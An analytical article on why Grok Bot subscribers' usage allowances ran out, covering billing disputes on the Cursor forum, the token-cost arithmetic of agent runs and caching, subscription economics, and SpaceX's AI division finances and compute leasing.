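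The best-documented case is in *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, a thread from around September 1. A customer with $275 in credits gave Grok Bot some long tasks for the weekend. About $100 of the credits were gone when the weekly meter reached 75%, and all of them were gone by 100%. Claude Opus 5 and a fast version of Grok 4.6 appeared in the usage log, though the customer was using neither in Cursor. The credits stopped falling when the customer stopped the bot. Another user reported usage of 52 million Claude Opus tokens with the weekly meter at 38%.

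A Cursor employee first replied that this was expected behavior and "not a metering error", because Grok Bot uses credits after the allowance runs out. The customer objected that the credits had started falling long before that, and the employee conceded the point. The employee then said that Grok Bot's helper agents run on the weekly allowance, so ordinary Cursor use must have consumed the credits. The customer answered that he had not touched Cursor while trying Grok Bot.

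The customer was probably right. In another thread, *Custom model usage keeps rising when exclusively using Grok or Composer*, someone told a user that Grok Bot was one of the main reasons their budget for other companies' models was shrinking. Switching those models off in Cursor's settings would not have helped, because that changes only the menu in the code editor.

Someone later wrote in the credits thread that Cursor had fixed the problem a few days earlier. The customer with the $275 replied that he had not got his credits back and had already cancelled. He recommended switching to Codex or Antigravity, competing tools from OpenAI and Google.

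Some of the confusion may have been about how Cursor displayed usage. In *Web agents consume both Cursor models and other models spending*, a commenter replying to shyyko.serhiy complained that Cursor's usage table listed Grok Bot's work under the monthly budget for Cursor's own models. Cursor's AI support assistant had apparently said this was a display issue and that nobody could move the entries. An AI assistant's answer is weak evidence about a billing system, and the commenter reasonably asked for a person to check whether the charges were real.

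Le Fil IA's November 18 coverage of Musk's reply, *Elon Musk l'admet, le modèle économique de l'IA Grok est mort* (2026), also reported billing anomalies. It attributed them to the integration of Cursor, which it described as drawing on the same quota. The article is an AI-written summary of a ZDNET France report, and no person checked it before publication. It gives no example of an anomaly, and it wrongly reports that Musk admitted that running the models costs far more than subscribers pay. The forum threads are much better evidence, though they are about August and September.

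### What a smaller allowance does to the meter

If SpaceX halved the allowance, a subscriber's meter would rise from 50% to 100%, or from 40% to 80%, without any new use. If it cut the allowance to a third, both subscribers would be over the limit.

In general, the new reading is the old one divided by the fraction of the allowance left after the cut. The table is based on the assumption that the meter stops at 100%.

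| Reading before the cut | Cut to three quarters | Cut to half | Cut to a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| 40% | 53% | 80% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 56% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

A jump to 100% therefore gives only a minimum size for the cut. If a cut alone took someone from 50% to 100%, it removed at least half of the allowance, and possibly nearly all of it. A jump that stopped short of 100% would show the actual size. For example, if a meter goes from 30% to 60% while the subscriber isn't using Grok Bot, that implies the allowance was cut by exactly half. But someone with 40% of the week's use left has less reason to post about it, and a journalist has less reason to quote them.

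The customer who wrote to Musk had run out three days into the week, with four left before the reset, which allows another estimate of the reduction. Someone who spreads a full allowance evenly over seven days has used about 43% of it after three. If this customer had worked at that pace, the new allowance could be at most about 43% of the old one. With half the old allowance, the same pace would have used about 86%, and slightly busier days than usual could account for the rest.

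The claim that Grok Bot now costs three times as much implies that the usage limit was cut to a third of what it was, while the other claim is that it was halved. Both could be true if SpaceX cut some plans more than others, or they could be two people's rough guesses about the same change. The reports fit a cut of half or more for the people who made them, but they can't establish its size or show how much the change affected the average subscriber.

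### Explanations other than a cut

A cut explains the overnight jumps well, but some of the other reports have better explanations.

People who say they were not using Grok Bot may mean that they gave it no instructions, but scheduled routines still run and count toward the weekly limit. A routine that runs every fifteen minutes runs 32 times in an eight-hour night. To move the meter from 50% to 100%, each run would have to use about 1.6% of the weekly allowance. At that rate a new allowance would last only 16 hours, so a subscriber with such a routine would run out on the first day of every week and would not be at 50% several days in. The routine would therefore have to be new, or a bot would have to get stuck on one very large job. This could easily happen to a few people, but is unlikely to have happened to many on the same weekend. Even for the developer who ran out in three days in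 September, Cursor's support staff attributed only a smaller share of the use to automations.

The rise from 56% to 100% in an hour could have happened without a cut if the user in TechSpot's report was on the $30 plan and had several bots working. The developer who used 65% of an Ultra allowance in one day was using about 8% an hour if he did so over eight hours. Premium has only 8% of Ultra's allowance on The X Subscription, so the same work would use up a week's Premium allowance in about an hour.

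A cut also can't explain why someone on a legacy plan would reach the limit in a week when they had used no agents, because they would have used none of their Grok Bot allowance, whatever its size. The shared pool on The X Subscription is the more natural explanation for people who ran out without using agents, although a cut to the pool would have made them run out sooner.

The caching problem that Chen reported in Grok Build in May is a precedent for a technical fault. The September developer's token counts can be used to estimate the effect of a similar fault in Grok Bot. Suppose that rereading a token costs a tenth as much as reading it for the first time, and that output tokens cost the same as input. With 84% cache reads, the work costs about a quarter of what it would without caching. If caching failed completely, the same work would use up the allowance four times as fast. A partial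 failure would be enough to explain the claim that Grok Bot had become three times as expensive.

Fixing the problem with credits could have had a similar effect. If Cursor had been wrongly charging some of Grok Bot's work to customers' credits and then started counting it toward the weekly allowance, the meter would have risen faster for the same work. But the forum comment about a fix appears to date from September, too early to explain a sudden rise in complaints at the end of October.

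If a meter moved while the subscriber was idle, the cause could be a cut to the limit, a recalculation of earlier use or a counting fault, but not a caching failure or a change in where Cursor charges new work. A cut can only push a meter up, so a meter that also fell before the weekly reset would suggest a recalculation or a fault. The only hint that this happened is the word "fluctuated" in International Business Times UK's report.

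## Why an agent costs more to run than a chatbot

A chatbot usually runs its model once for each question, while an agent runs its model again after every action. Each time, the model has to reread the whole job so far, which accounts for most of the extra cost.

### One run, step by step

In the earlier example of the bot that enters emailed invoices into accounting software, the model first reads the task, its standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. It then writes a short decision, such as to open the attachment. The bot's computer opens it and returns the contents as text or a screenshot. The model retains nothing between steps, so the bot's software resends all the earlier material, followed by the model's decision and the result. The model writes the next action, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final report.

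At list prices, the cost of the run is a sum over all its steps:

cost = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

At each step, the input is everything the model reads and the output is everything it writes, including reasoning the user may never see. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for this hidden reasoning too, according to *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026).

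An agent's instructions alone can be long. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents on Apple computers, reproduces the instructions for OpenClaw, another personal agent. They come to more than 33,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 tokens, before the user has asked for anything.

Suppose the invoice run starts with 10,000 tokens and takes 40 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 500. The model reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 12,000 at the second and 88,000 at the last, for a total of 1.96 million. It writes 20,000 in total. xAI's model page *grok-4.6* lists prices of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, so the run costs $3.92 for reading and $0.12 for writing, or $4.04 altogether. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) gives the same prices for the newer model.

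A chat answer with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.007. The 40-step run therefore costs as much as 577 chat answers. A $30 monthly plan brings in about $6.92 a week, which is less than the list price of two such runs.

A run that starts with *S* tokens, adds *a* tokens per step and takes *n* steps has a total input of *n* × *S* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the example to 80 steps raises its input from 1.96 million to 7.12 million tokens, or 3.6 times as much. *Agentic Context Management* (Dadhich, 2026) derives the same kind of growth for any agent that sends its full history at every turn. Dadhich works for a company that sells software for shortening those histories, but the algebra is easy to check.

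*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with agents that explored Street View for up to 40 steps to work out their location or find objects. Each step added an image and text that the model had to process again at every later step, so long runs became costly.

Chatbots also resend the earlier conversation with each new message, as *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) explains. But a person has to type every message, so the history stays short. If the chat user above asks nine follow-up questions of 100 tokens each and gets answers of the same length, the whole conversation costs about 12 cents.

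### What prompt caching saves

xAI does not have to process all of those 1.96 million tokens from scratch. Prompt caching lets it reuse the stored results of earlier steps, provided that each request begins with the same text as the one before. xAI charges $0.50 per million cached tokens, a quarter of the normal input price.

In the example, the run has 10,000 new input tokens at the start and 2,000 at each of the next 39 steps, for a total of 88,000. These cost 17.6 cents, and the other 1.872 million input tokens, which are cached, cost 93.6 cents. With 12 cents for output, the run costs $1.23 with caching instead of $4.04 without it, and a week of the $30 plan pays for five runs instead of one.

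| Steps in the run | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | $0.41 | $0.17 |
| 20 | 580,000 | $1.22 | $0.42 |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | $4.04 | $1.23 |
| 80 | 7,120,000 | $14.48 | $4.05 |

Caching makes rereading cheaper, but the amount of rereading still grows with the square of the number of steps. Even at the discounted rate, rereading makes up three quarters of the cost of the 40-step run.

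The example also assumes that caching works perfectly. *Grok 4.6 pricing 2026* (Kharisma, 2026) reports that 90.3% of Grok 4.6's input tokens came from the cache on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter customers paid an average of about $0.74 per million input tokens. At that price, the 40-step run would cost $1.58.

Very long runs also cost more per token. When a request reaches 200,000 tokens, xAI charges a higher rate for every token in it, including the first 200,000, as Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes* (2026) recorded in July. Mem0, which sells memory software for agents, lists the higher rates for Grok 4.7 as $4 for input, $1 for cached input and $12 for output, double the normal rates.

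The run in the example would reach the threshold at step 96, and real jobs can take that long. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took about 103 turns per task on average. If the invoice run took 103 steps, it would cost $7.27 even with perfect caching, more than the $30 plan brings in per week. The last eight steps would account for $1.75 of that.

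### What researchers have measured

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the largest published study of agents' token use, tested agents based on eight models on 500 real software problems, with four attempts at each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-answer reasoning problem. The invented invoice run is not an extreme case, since it uses about 800 times as many tokens as the chat answer. In a breakdown of costs for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached rereading was the largest expense in every phase of the work.

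The cost of a task is hard to predict. When a model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive attempt typically used twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Success rates stopped improving beyond a moderate level of spending, and agents in the expensive attempts repeatedly opened and edited the same files. Agents also tended to spend more on problems that no model solved, probably because they could not reliably recognize when to give up.

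Bai and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their token use before starting. The estimates were almost always too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39 (1 would be perfect). Experts' time estimates were not much help either. Of the tasks they expected to take a programmer under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A Grok Bot subscriber with 20% of the week's allowance left therefore can't reliably tell whether the next job will fit.

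*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found less variation in a narrower experiment, with 2,700 runs of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on five coding tasks. The cost of repeated runs with identical instructions and settings typically differed from the average by a factor of about 1.34. Replacing a full description of the task with a bare statement of what the user wanted raised the cost by 29.7% on average, and by 115% on one task. The setting that controls how long the model reasons had a much larger effect, with the average run costing 12 cents at the lowest setting and 56 cents at the highest.

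Smékal's results seem to conflict with the other study's on what accounts for most of the cost. He found that output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, and that 96.3% of input came from the cache. He concluded that trimming the history would save little and reducing the number of turns would save more.

This depends on the price list, as Smékal points out. xAI charges only 12 times as much for an output token as for a cached one, so rereading makes up more of the bill. At Grok 4.6's prices, cached rereading would account for about 67% of the cost of Smékal's mix of tokens, and output for 23%. Shorter histories should therefore save a Grok user more than they would have saved him, though fewer turns help in both cases.

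The choice of model also affects the cost, even at the same price per token. In the study by Bai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same tasks. Grok 4.7 produces far more output per task than Grok 4.6, which roughly doubles the cost per task at its highest reasoning setting, according to Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026).

Allowances may also have run out early because SpaceXAI switched Grok Bot to Grok 4.7. The company trained this model to work with Grok Bot's software, spend longer on difficult tasks and check its work more carefully, so the same jobs would have used more tokens. But Grok 4.7 came out on September 21, almost six weeks before the complaints peaked, so a switch would explain a sudden change at Halloween only if the company made it then. It also wouldn't explain meters that jumped while no bot was working.

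### Screens, waiting and parallel bots

Most of these measurements are of coding agents, which work mainly with text. Grok Bot also operates ordinary apps through the screen, which requires a new screenshot after each click. Screenshots take up most of the tokens in such work, according to *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026). Connectors avoid the need for screenshots, but the agents in that study often did not use equivalent tools. Even the reasoning model used one on fewer than a quarter of the tasks where a tool was available.

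Deleting old screenshots from an agent's history can increase the number of tokens it uses. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) reports a test of this on 51 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent used 1.64 million tokens per task with up to ten screenshots in its history and 1.76 million with only three, because it needed 78 steps instead of 67. It also completed slightly fewer tasks with three. Deleting material from the middle of a history can also reduce the savings from caching, because the cache works only up to the first change in the text.

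Summarizing can work better. Mao and colleagues kept selected images and replaced the rest of the history with a short summary before each planning step. This cut the planning model's tokens by 57–61% and largely preserved accuracy. But a careless summary can omit information the agent needs. Dadhich cites a case in which shrinking a history from 18,282 tokens to 122 reduced accuracy from 66.7% to 57.1%, below what the model achieved with no history.

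Routines that a user teaches once and repeats every week offer a larger saving. A system could turn the routine into an ordinary program that clicks the same buttons without using a model. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) tested this on seven kinds of task with three models and found savings each time a program replaced the agent. But producing the program uses tokens, the attempt can fail, and the agent has to take over when the program breaks, so this saves money overall only for jobs that recur often enough. SpaceX has not explained how much of a saved routine Grok Bot repeats without its model.

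Jobs that involve waiting can cost more because AI companies keep cached material for a limited time. One of Anthropic's caching options, for example, lasts five minutes. Suppose the bot writes to the supplier about a missing order number and the reply arrives the next day. If xAI has discarded the cache by then, the model has to reread the whole history at full price. With 90,000 tokens of history, the input for that one step costs 18 cents instead of about 5.

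The cloud computer adds a cost separate from tokens, because it has to be available when a routine starts at 3 a.m. SpaceX has not published this cost. Even at one cent an hour, a machine running continuously would cost $7.30 a month, almost a quarter of the revenue from a $30 plan. SpaceX could reduce this by putting idle machines to sleep.

Running several bots at once increases spending per hour, but it doesn't necessarily increase the cost of a given job. Five bots processing five invoices cost five times as much as one bot processing one, so the cost per invoice is the same. Splitting one long job among several bots can lower its cost, because each bot has a shorter history to reread. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) reports a test in which a single agent read 1.02 million tokens to complete a crafting task in a text-based game, while an agent that delegated parts of the work to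 copies of itself read 184,000 in total. The second agent and its copies wrote twice as much as the single agent, but at Grok 4.6's prices their work would still have cost about 21 cents instead of 55. The saving disappears if the bots spend much of their time reading one another's messages.

### How to make an allowance last

In the Cursor forum thread *Grok Bot Ultra users*, the first recommendation to the developer who had run out in three days was to start a fresh conversation for each task. In the example above, two 40-step jobs would cost $1.23 each in separate conversations. In a single conversation, the second would cost $2.82, because the bot would keep rereading the first.

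Several people in the thread had not known that this was possible. SpaceX presents each bot as a colleague with a role, so they had kept one long conversation with each. Grok Bot's design thus encouraged an expensive habit, and SpaceX paid for it until the subscriber reached the limit. One user believed that only new messages counted toward the limit. Another complained that the product needed a button to clear the chat, and instead created a new group chat with a single bot each time. Old conversations don't add to usage if left alone, because a bot rereads one only when it receives a new message there.

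A high share of cache reads is weak evidence that conversations are too long, because any agent doing ordinary work can be expected to have one. In the example, cache reads make up 83% of all tokens in a fresh run of only ten steps and 95% in a run of 40. The developer's share, which the person advising him took as the sign that his conversations were too long, was about 84%.

The thread also advises people to space out their routines, warning that one that runs every few minutes will run about 100 times a day. That is the rate for a routine that runs every 15 minutes; one that runs every five minutes would run 288 times. A bot that checks an inbox in three steps, starting from 10,000 tokens, would cost about 5 cents per check at API prices, even if there were no new mail. Checking every 15 minutes would cost $32 a week, more than the $30 plan brings in over a month. Checking once an hour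 would cost $8 a week.

The other recommendation was to give recurring jobs their own bot. In a main chat with 90,000 tokens of history, the same inbox check would reread an extra 80,000 tokens at each of its three steps, adding 12 cents to a 5-cent job.

### Why flat prices attract heavy users

The time people have to read a chatbot's answers limits how much it costs to run. Someone who asked 100 questions a day, seven days a week, would use $4.90 worth of tokens at the prices above, less than the $30 plan brings in. Agents remove this limit because they work while the subscriber is doing something else. Bai and colleagues argue that subscriptions suit chatbots because a typical user's consumption is predictable and bounded, and that agents break this assumption.

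Suppose that 100 people subscribe to the $30 plan, and each run costs the company $1.23. Ninety of them use two runs a week, and the other ten use 40. The plan brings in $692 a week, and the 580 runs cost $715, so the company loses $23 a week. The ten heavy users account for 69% of the compute but only 10% of the revenue. The other ninety are profitable, paying $623 a week for runs that cost $222.

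Raising the price could increase the loss. At $40, a person who needs two runs a week may decide that the plan isn't worth it, while one who needs 40 still has a bargain. If half of the light users leave, weekly revenue falls to $508 but the cost falls only to $604, so the loss grows from about $22 to $96 a week. Economists call this adverse selection. It is common in insurance, where the people most eager to buy are often those who expect to claim most.

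A limit works better. If the company keeps the original price but caps each subscriber at 20 runs a week, its costs fall to $468 and it makes a profit of $224. Ninety of the hundred subscribers never notice. The other ten lose half their runs, and they are the people who rely on the product most and are most likely to complain online. A company in SpaceX's position therefore has a strong financial reason to cut allowances before raising prices.

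The cost per token has been falling, but Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reported in July that the decline had not kept pace with the growth in token use. Musk told analysts in October that people used Grok Bot more each week as it became more useful, according to TechSpot.

### The $14,000 estimate

The best-known figure for the gap between subscription and token prices is for OpenAI and comes from a June 2026 test by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm ran long coding and agent tasks on OpenAI and Anthropic subscriptions until the weekly limits ran out, then calculated what the same tokens would have cost at API prices. TechSpot reported at the time that a fully used $200 ChatGPT plan came to as much as $14,000 a month, or up to 70 times its price, and a $200 Claude plan to about $8,000. The usual rule of thumb had been about $2,000, according to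 Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*.

Such estimates vary widely. By July, SemiAnalysis was putting OpenAI's $200 plan at around $12,000, according to a summary by Fireside Alpha (2026). One programmer measured his own use of OpenAI's $100 plan in *How Much OpenCode + GPT 5.6 Usage Do You Get*. He used 407 million tokens in three days, about 90% of them cached, and estimated that the full allowance was worth $2,200 a month, or 22 times what he paid.

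These figures show what a customer would save by subscribing, not what OpenAI spends, because an API price includes the seller's profit. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI starts to lose money on the $200 plan when a subscriber uses more than 5.7% of the allowance. At API prices, 5.7% of $14,000 is about $800, four times the subscription fee, so SemiAnalysis must have assumed that serving the tokens costs OpenAI about a quarter of their API price. On that assumption, a fully used plan would cost OpenAI about $3,500 a month, still far more than the customer pays.

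Even the one-quarter ratio of serving cost to price is uncertain. According to Fireside Alpha, the same analysts put Anthropic's gross margin on API sales above 85%, which would make its serving cost less than 15% of the price. At that margin, Anthropic would break even on its $200 plan at about 17% of full use, rather than the 10% SemiAnalysis estimated.

Grok's list price is an especially poor guide to its serving costs. SpaceXAI built Grok 4.7 on a larger base model than Grok 4.6 but kept the price the same. Larger models generally need more computing per token, so the company probably accepted a smaller margin. It also charges much less than its competitors. Its launch post lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 for input and $20 for output, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. Because SpaceXAI charges less, its costs may well be a larger share of its API price than its competitors' costs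 are of theirs.

The September developer's token counts allow a rough estimate for Grok Bot. The 284 million tokens that moved his meter by 34 points would have cost at least $210 at Grok 4.6's API prices, assuming that the cache was used as often as he reported and that the remaining tokens were all input. His full weekly allowance was therefore worth about $620, or $2,700 a month. That is 13 times the price of his $200 plan, a far smaller multiple than SemiAnalysis found for ChatGPT.

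If SpaceX's serving cost was a quarter of the API price, his full allowance cost the company about $155 a week, while his subscription brought in $46. SpaceX would have lost money on any similar subscriber who used more than about 30% of the allowance. Halving the allowance would have cut the maximum cost to about $77 a week, but SpaceX would still have needed other Ultra subscribers to leave much of their allowance unused.

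## What SpaceX's accounts show about growth, revenue and compute

SpaceX's accounts don't isolate Grok Bot, because the company reports its AI results as one division, Super Intelligence, which contains the Grok apps, Cursor, the social network X and the leasing of data center capacity to other AI companies. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report that US law requires from listed companies, covers July through September, which includes Grok Bot's first seven weeks on sale. Executives added some user figures in a call with analysts on October 20. The filing and the call are more reliable than a reply on X, because companies risk lawsuits and fines if they mislead investors.

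### How fast Grok Bot grew

Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told the analysts that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, double the number in September, as Osmonbekov reported. She called businesses "the fastest-growing category" and said they used the bot for IT, sales, marketing and engineering. Musk added that people were using it more each week.

A paid weekly user is presumably someone with a paid plan who used Grok Bot at least once that week. Many of these people had subscribed to Cursor or SuperGrok for other reasons, some before Grok Bot existed. A programmer on the $20 Cursor Pro plan who tried the bot once would count the same as an Ultra subscriber with five bots running all week.

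The figure also doesn't show how many people keep using the bot. The 800,000 could be regular users, or a stream of newcomers who mostly give up after a week. It is unclear whether the count includes employees whose only access in September was through the two free weeks for enterprise customers.

Some of the growth probably came from opening access to the $20 and $30 plans at the end of August. The X Subscription went on sale on October 12, probably too late to have much effect.

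Musk presented the rise in use per person as good news, and it does suggest that people found the bot useful. But if SpaceX spends $80 on serving Grok Bot for every $100 of revenue from it, and subscribers do 20% more work on the same plans, the cost rises to $96 while revenue stays at $100.

Business customers may be more profitable, since legacy Teams plans charge for extra use by default. But the "fastest-growing category" can still be small. For example, if business users went from 5,000 to 20,000 while individual users went from 395,000 to 780,000, business users would have grown much faster but still be only 2.5% of the total.

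SpaceX does not appear to have published a newer user count by early December. If the count had kept doubling every month, it would have reached 3.2 million by then, though the tighter limits may have slowed growth.

### The Super Intelligence division

The division made an operating profit, and its revenue was more than nine times that of a year earlier.

| Quarter | Revenue | Operating result |
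|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $813 million | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $2.56 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $7.56 billion | Profit of $431 million |

The AI division had become SpaceX's largest business by revenue, ahead of the division that runs the Starlink satellite internet service, which brought in $5.25 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Starlink's division was still far more profitable, with operating income of $2.37 billion. Begeek reported that the AI division's profit would have been about $1.6 billion without roughly $1.2 billion in one-off costs from the purchase of Cursor.

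Most of the growth came from leasing. SpaceX signed an agreement with Anthropic in May and another with Google in June. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported that the division's second-quarter revenue came "almost entirely" from renting out GPUs, the chips that run AI models, but its figures don't fully support this. One customer, probably Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue of $7.8 billion, or about $1.5 billion. That was more than four fifths of the division's growth over the previous year, but only about three fifths of its revenue.

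The third quarter was the first in which SpaceX earned rent for all three months. *SpaceX三季度营收145.8亿美元超预期，AI算力租赁收入占比首次过半* (2026), an analysis by Dolphin Research on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, attributes the division's growth mainly to this and to higher revenue from Grok. Osmonbekov attributes much of the growth to two tenants, Anthropic and Google. Google probably contributed little that quarter, because its monthly payments of $920 million run from October 2026 to June 2029, according to *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a New York Times report.

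The division's 52% share of SpaceX's revenue included X, Grok and Cursor as well as compute leasing, but some coverage attributes all of it to leasing. TechRadar's summary of *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) states that SpaceX makes more than half its money by renting out computing power. For that to be true, X, Grok and Cursor would have had to bring in less than $300 million between them in the third quarter. The division had earned $813 million a year earlier, before the leases and before SpaceX bought Cursor.

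The AI division also spent more than twice its revenue on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips in the third quarter. This capital spending came to $16.444 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), or 84% of SpaceX's $19.6 billion total. In the previous quarter, AI accounted for $15.8 billion of the $18.4 billion total, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. SpaceX told investors to expect total capital spending of $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter.

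A company can spend $16.4 billion on equipment in a quarter and still report a profit because it spreads the expense over the equipment's useful life. If SpaceX writes off its AI equipment over five years, that $16.4 billion would reduce profit by about $820 million a quarter once the equipment is in service. The $431 million profit therefore reflects only a small part of SpaceX's recent spending. As more of the new chips go into service, the division will need more revenue to stay profitable.

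### How much revenue Grok Bot could bring in

The user count and plan prices put rough limits on Grok Bot's revenue. At the prices of The X Subscription, 800,000 users would bring in $24 million a month if they all paid $30, and $160 million if they all paid $200.

| Average price per month | Monthly revenue | Quarterly revenue | Compared with the division's third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
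| $20 | $16 million | $48 million | 0.6% |
| $30 | $24 million | $72 million | 1.0% |
| $100 | $80 million | $240 million | 3.2% |
| $200 | $160 million | $480 million | 6.3% |

The table includes a $20 row because the cheapest legacy Cursor plan also includes Grok Bot. SuperGrok Heavy costs $300, but the average could exceed $200 only if a large share of users were on that plan. Most people probably chose cheaper plans, so the true average is likely well below $200.

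The table compares October's users with revenue from the third quarter, which ended in September, when Grok Bot had about 400,000 users. Even if all of them had paid $200 a month from launch day, their subscriptions would have brought in about $134 million that quarter, less than 2% of the division's revenue.

On-demand charges and separately negotiated business contracts could raise the total. But subscriptions also pay for other products. If SpaceX credited a third of each subscription to Grok Bot, the range of $24 million to $160 million a month would fall to $8 million to $53 million. SpaceX could make Grok Bot look cheap or expensive to run by changing that share, even if customers paid the same and each task cost the same.

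Another way to measure revenue is to count only the money SpaceX would not have earned without Grok Bot. A new customer who takes the $100 plan for the bot adds $100. A programmer who was already paying for Cursor adds nothing, unless they would otherwise have cancelled. By this measure, the first few weeks probably looked especially bad, because SpaceX launched Grok Bot by adding it to plans people already had.

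Leasing compute brings SpaceX far more than Grok Bot does. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity it ordered, and 凤凰网 reports that this was due in December. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) gives the same figure for what Anthropic already spends. With Google's $920 million, the two tenants would pay about $4 billion a month, or 25 times the highest estimate for Grok Bot.

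Dolphin Research forecasts similar proportions for the end of 2026, with $54.5 billion a year from leasing to five customers, $6–8 billion from Cursor and about $8 billion from Grok. At $160 million a month, Grok Bot would bring in $1.9 billion a year, or 12–14% of the forecast for Grok and Cursor combined.

### What the same chips could earn

When SpaceX uses a chip to serve Grok Bot, it gives up the rent it could have earned on that chip. Economists would call this lost rent an opportunity cost. It doesn't appear in a company's accounts, which record what the chip cost.

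Google's lease gives a rough idea of the amount. It covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, so Google pays about $8,360 a month for each one, or $11.46 an hour. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026), another account of the same New York Times report, puts Google's payments at roughly $800 million a month, which would be about $10 an hour per GPU. The higher figure is better supported because 凤凰网 attributes it to SpaceX's filings.

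Google pays $8,360 a month per GPU. To bring in as much from subscriptions, a GPU would have to serve about 279 subscribers on the $30 Premium plan or 42 on the $200 Ultra plan. This may be possible, because a GPU can process several people's requests at once and most people's bots are idle for much of the week. But each Ultra subscriber has 12.5 times the allowance of a Premium subscriber, so if everyone used their full allowance, the 42 Ultra subscribers would need almost twice as much computing as the 279 Premium subscribers.

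By the same calculation, total Grok Bot revenue of $24 million a month equals the rent on about 2,900 GPUs, and $160 million equals the rent on about 19,100. If Grok Bot needs more GPUs than its revenue would cover, SpaceX would earn more by leasing them out. SpaceX has not published how many GPUs Grok Bot uses.

Musk told analysts that SpaceX aimed to split its compute "50-50" between its own AI products and other companies. Grok Bot gets only part of SpaceX's half, which also covers the Grok chatbot, Cursor and the training of new models. Musk acknowledged that demand for Grok could change the split. He also said that Grok Bot might end up using most of the division's compute, in which case the split would no longer be even.

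Such a shift would require an enormous number of subscribers. Musk has said that his company added more than a million AI chips, according to 凤凰网. If half a million of them could each earn what Google pays, they would bring in about $4.2 billion a month. Grok Bot would need 21 million subscribers at $200, or 139 million at $30, to match that. (Many of the chips are probably older and would rent for less, and rents would fall if SpaceX put that many on the market at once.)

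Musk also told analysts that SpaceX was "hounded relentlessly" by companies looking for compute, from the largest cloud providers to smaller firms, and that customers were renewing contracts at higher prices. He said it was "not impossible" that the payback period for compute, the time a new data center takes to earn back what it cost to build, would fall to six months in 2027. At Google's rate, six months' rent on one GPU is about $50,000, so SpaceX would achieve a six-month payback if it could buy and install a GPU for that amount. Dolphin Research estimated that the payback period was already under a year.

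By early August, SpaceX's shares had fallen by about half from their June peak, so Musk had good reason to make demand for compute sound strong when he spoke to investors. But at least two large companies did sign leases at these prices. With a payback period that short, Musk would need a strong reason to give more chips to a $30 subscription.

Internal messages reported by the New York Times suggest that Musk thought this way. 凤凰网 reports that in August, the month Grok Bot launched, he briefly renamed a group chat of SpaceX's AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He made some engineers justify their GPU use every week and warned that anyone who wasted GPUs could lose their job. According to Faisal, he told staff that the money each chip earned mattered most. Udinmwen's article adds that he sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator.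 These articles all rely on the Times's reporting, so they do not confirm one another.

If Musk was thinking of opportunity cost on November 1, Grok Bot might not have been losing money in the ordinary sense. Suppose a GPU costs SpaceX $2,500 a month in equipment, electricity and staff, and the subscribers it serves pay $4,000. The accounts would show a $1,500 profit, but SpaceX could have made $5,860 by leasing the GPU to Google, so Musk could reasonably have called the service unsustainable.

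The timing of the leases also fits the tighter limits. Google's payments began in October, and SpaceX was due to finish handing over Anthropic's capacity in December, so it was committing large numbers of chips to tenants just as subscribers' allowances began to run out early. This evidence is only circumstantial, because SpaceX was also adding chips and may have had enough for both tenants and subscribers.

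The opportunity cost of using a chip for Grok Bot also depends on whether SpaceX could rent that chip to someone else. Google leases GPUs from SpaceX in huge blocks for years at a time, so SpaceX cannot rent it a few that are idle at 3 a.m. Running a user's overnight routine on those idle chips costs little beyond electricity. The cost becomes large when SpaceX has to reserve more chips for Grok Bot's busiest hours.

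Anthropic's leases with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), which cites Anthropic's filings. But either side can end them on 90 days' notice once the initial terms expire in January and March 2027. If Anthropic left and no other customer replaced it, SpaceX would have many spare chips and would give up much less rent by using chips to serve Grok Bot.

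### A loss-making product in a profitable division

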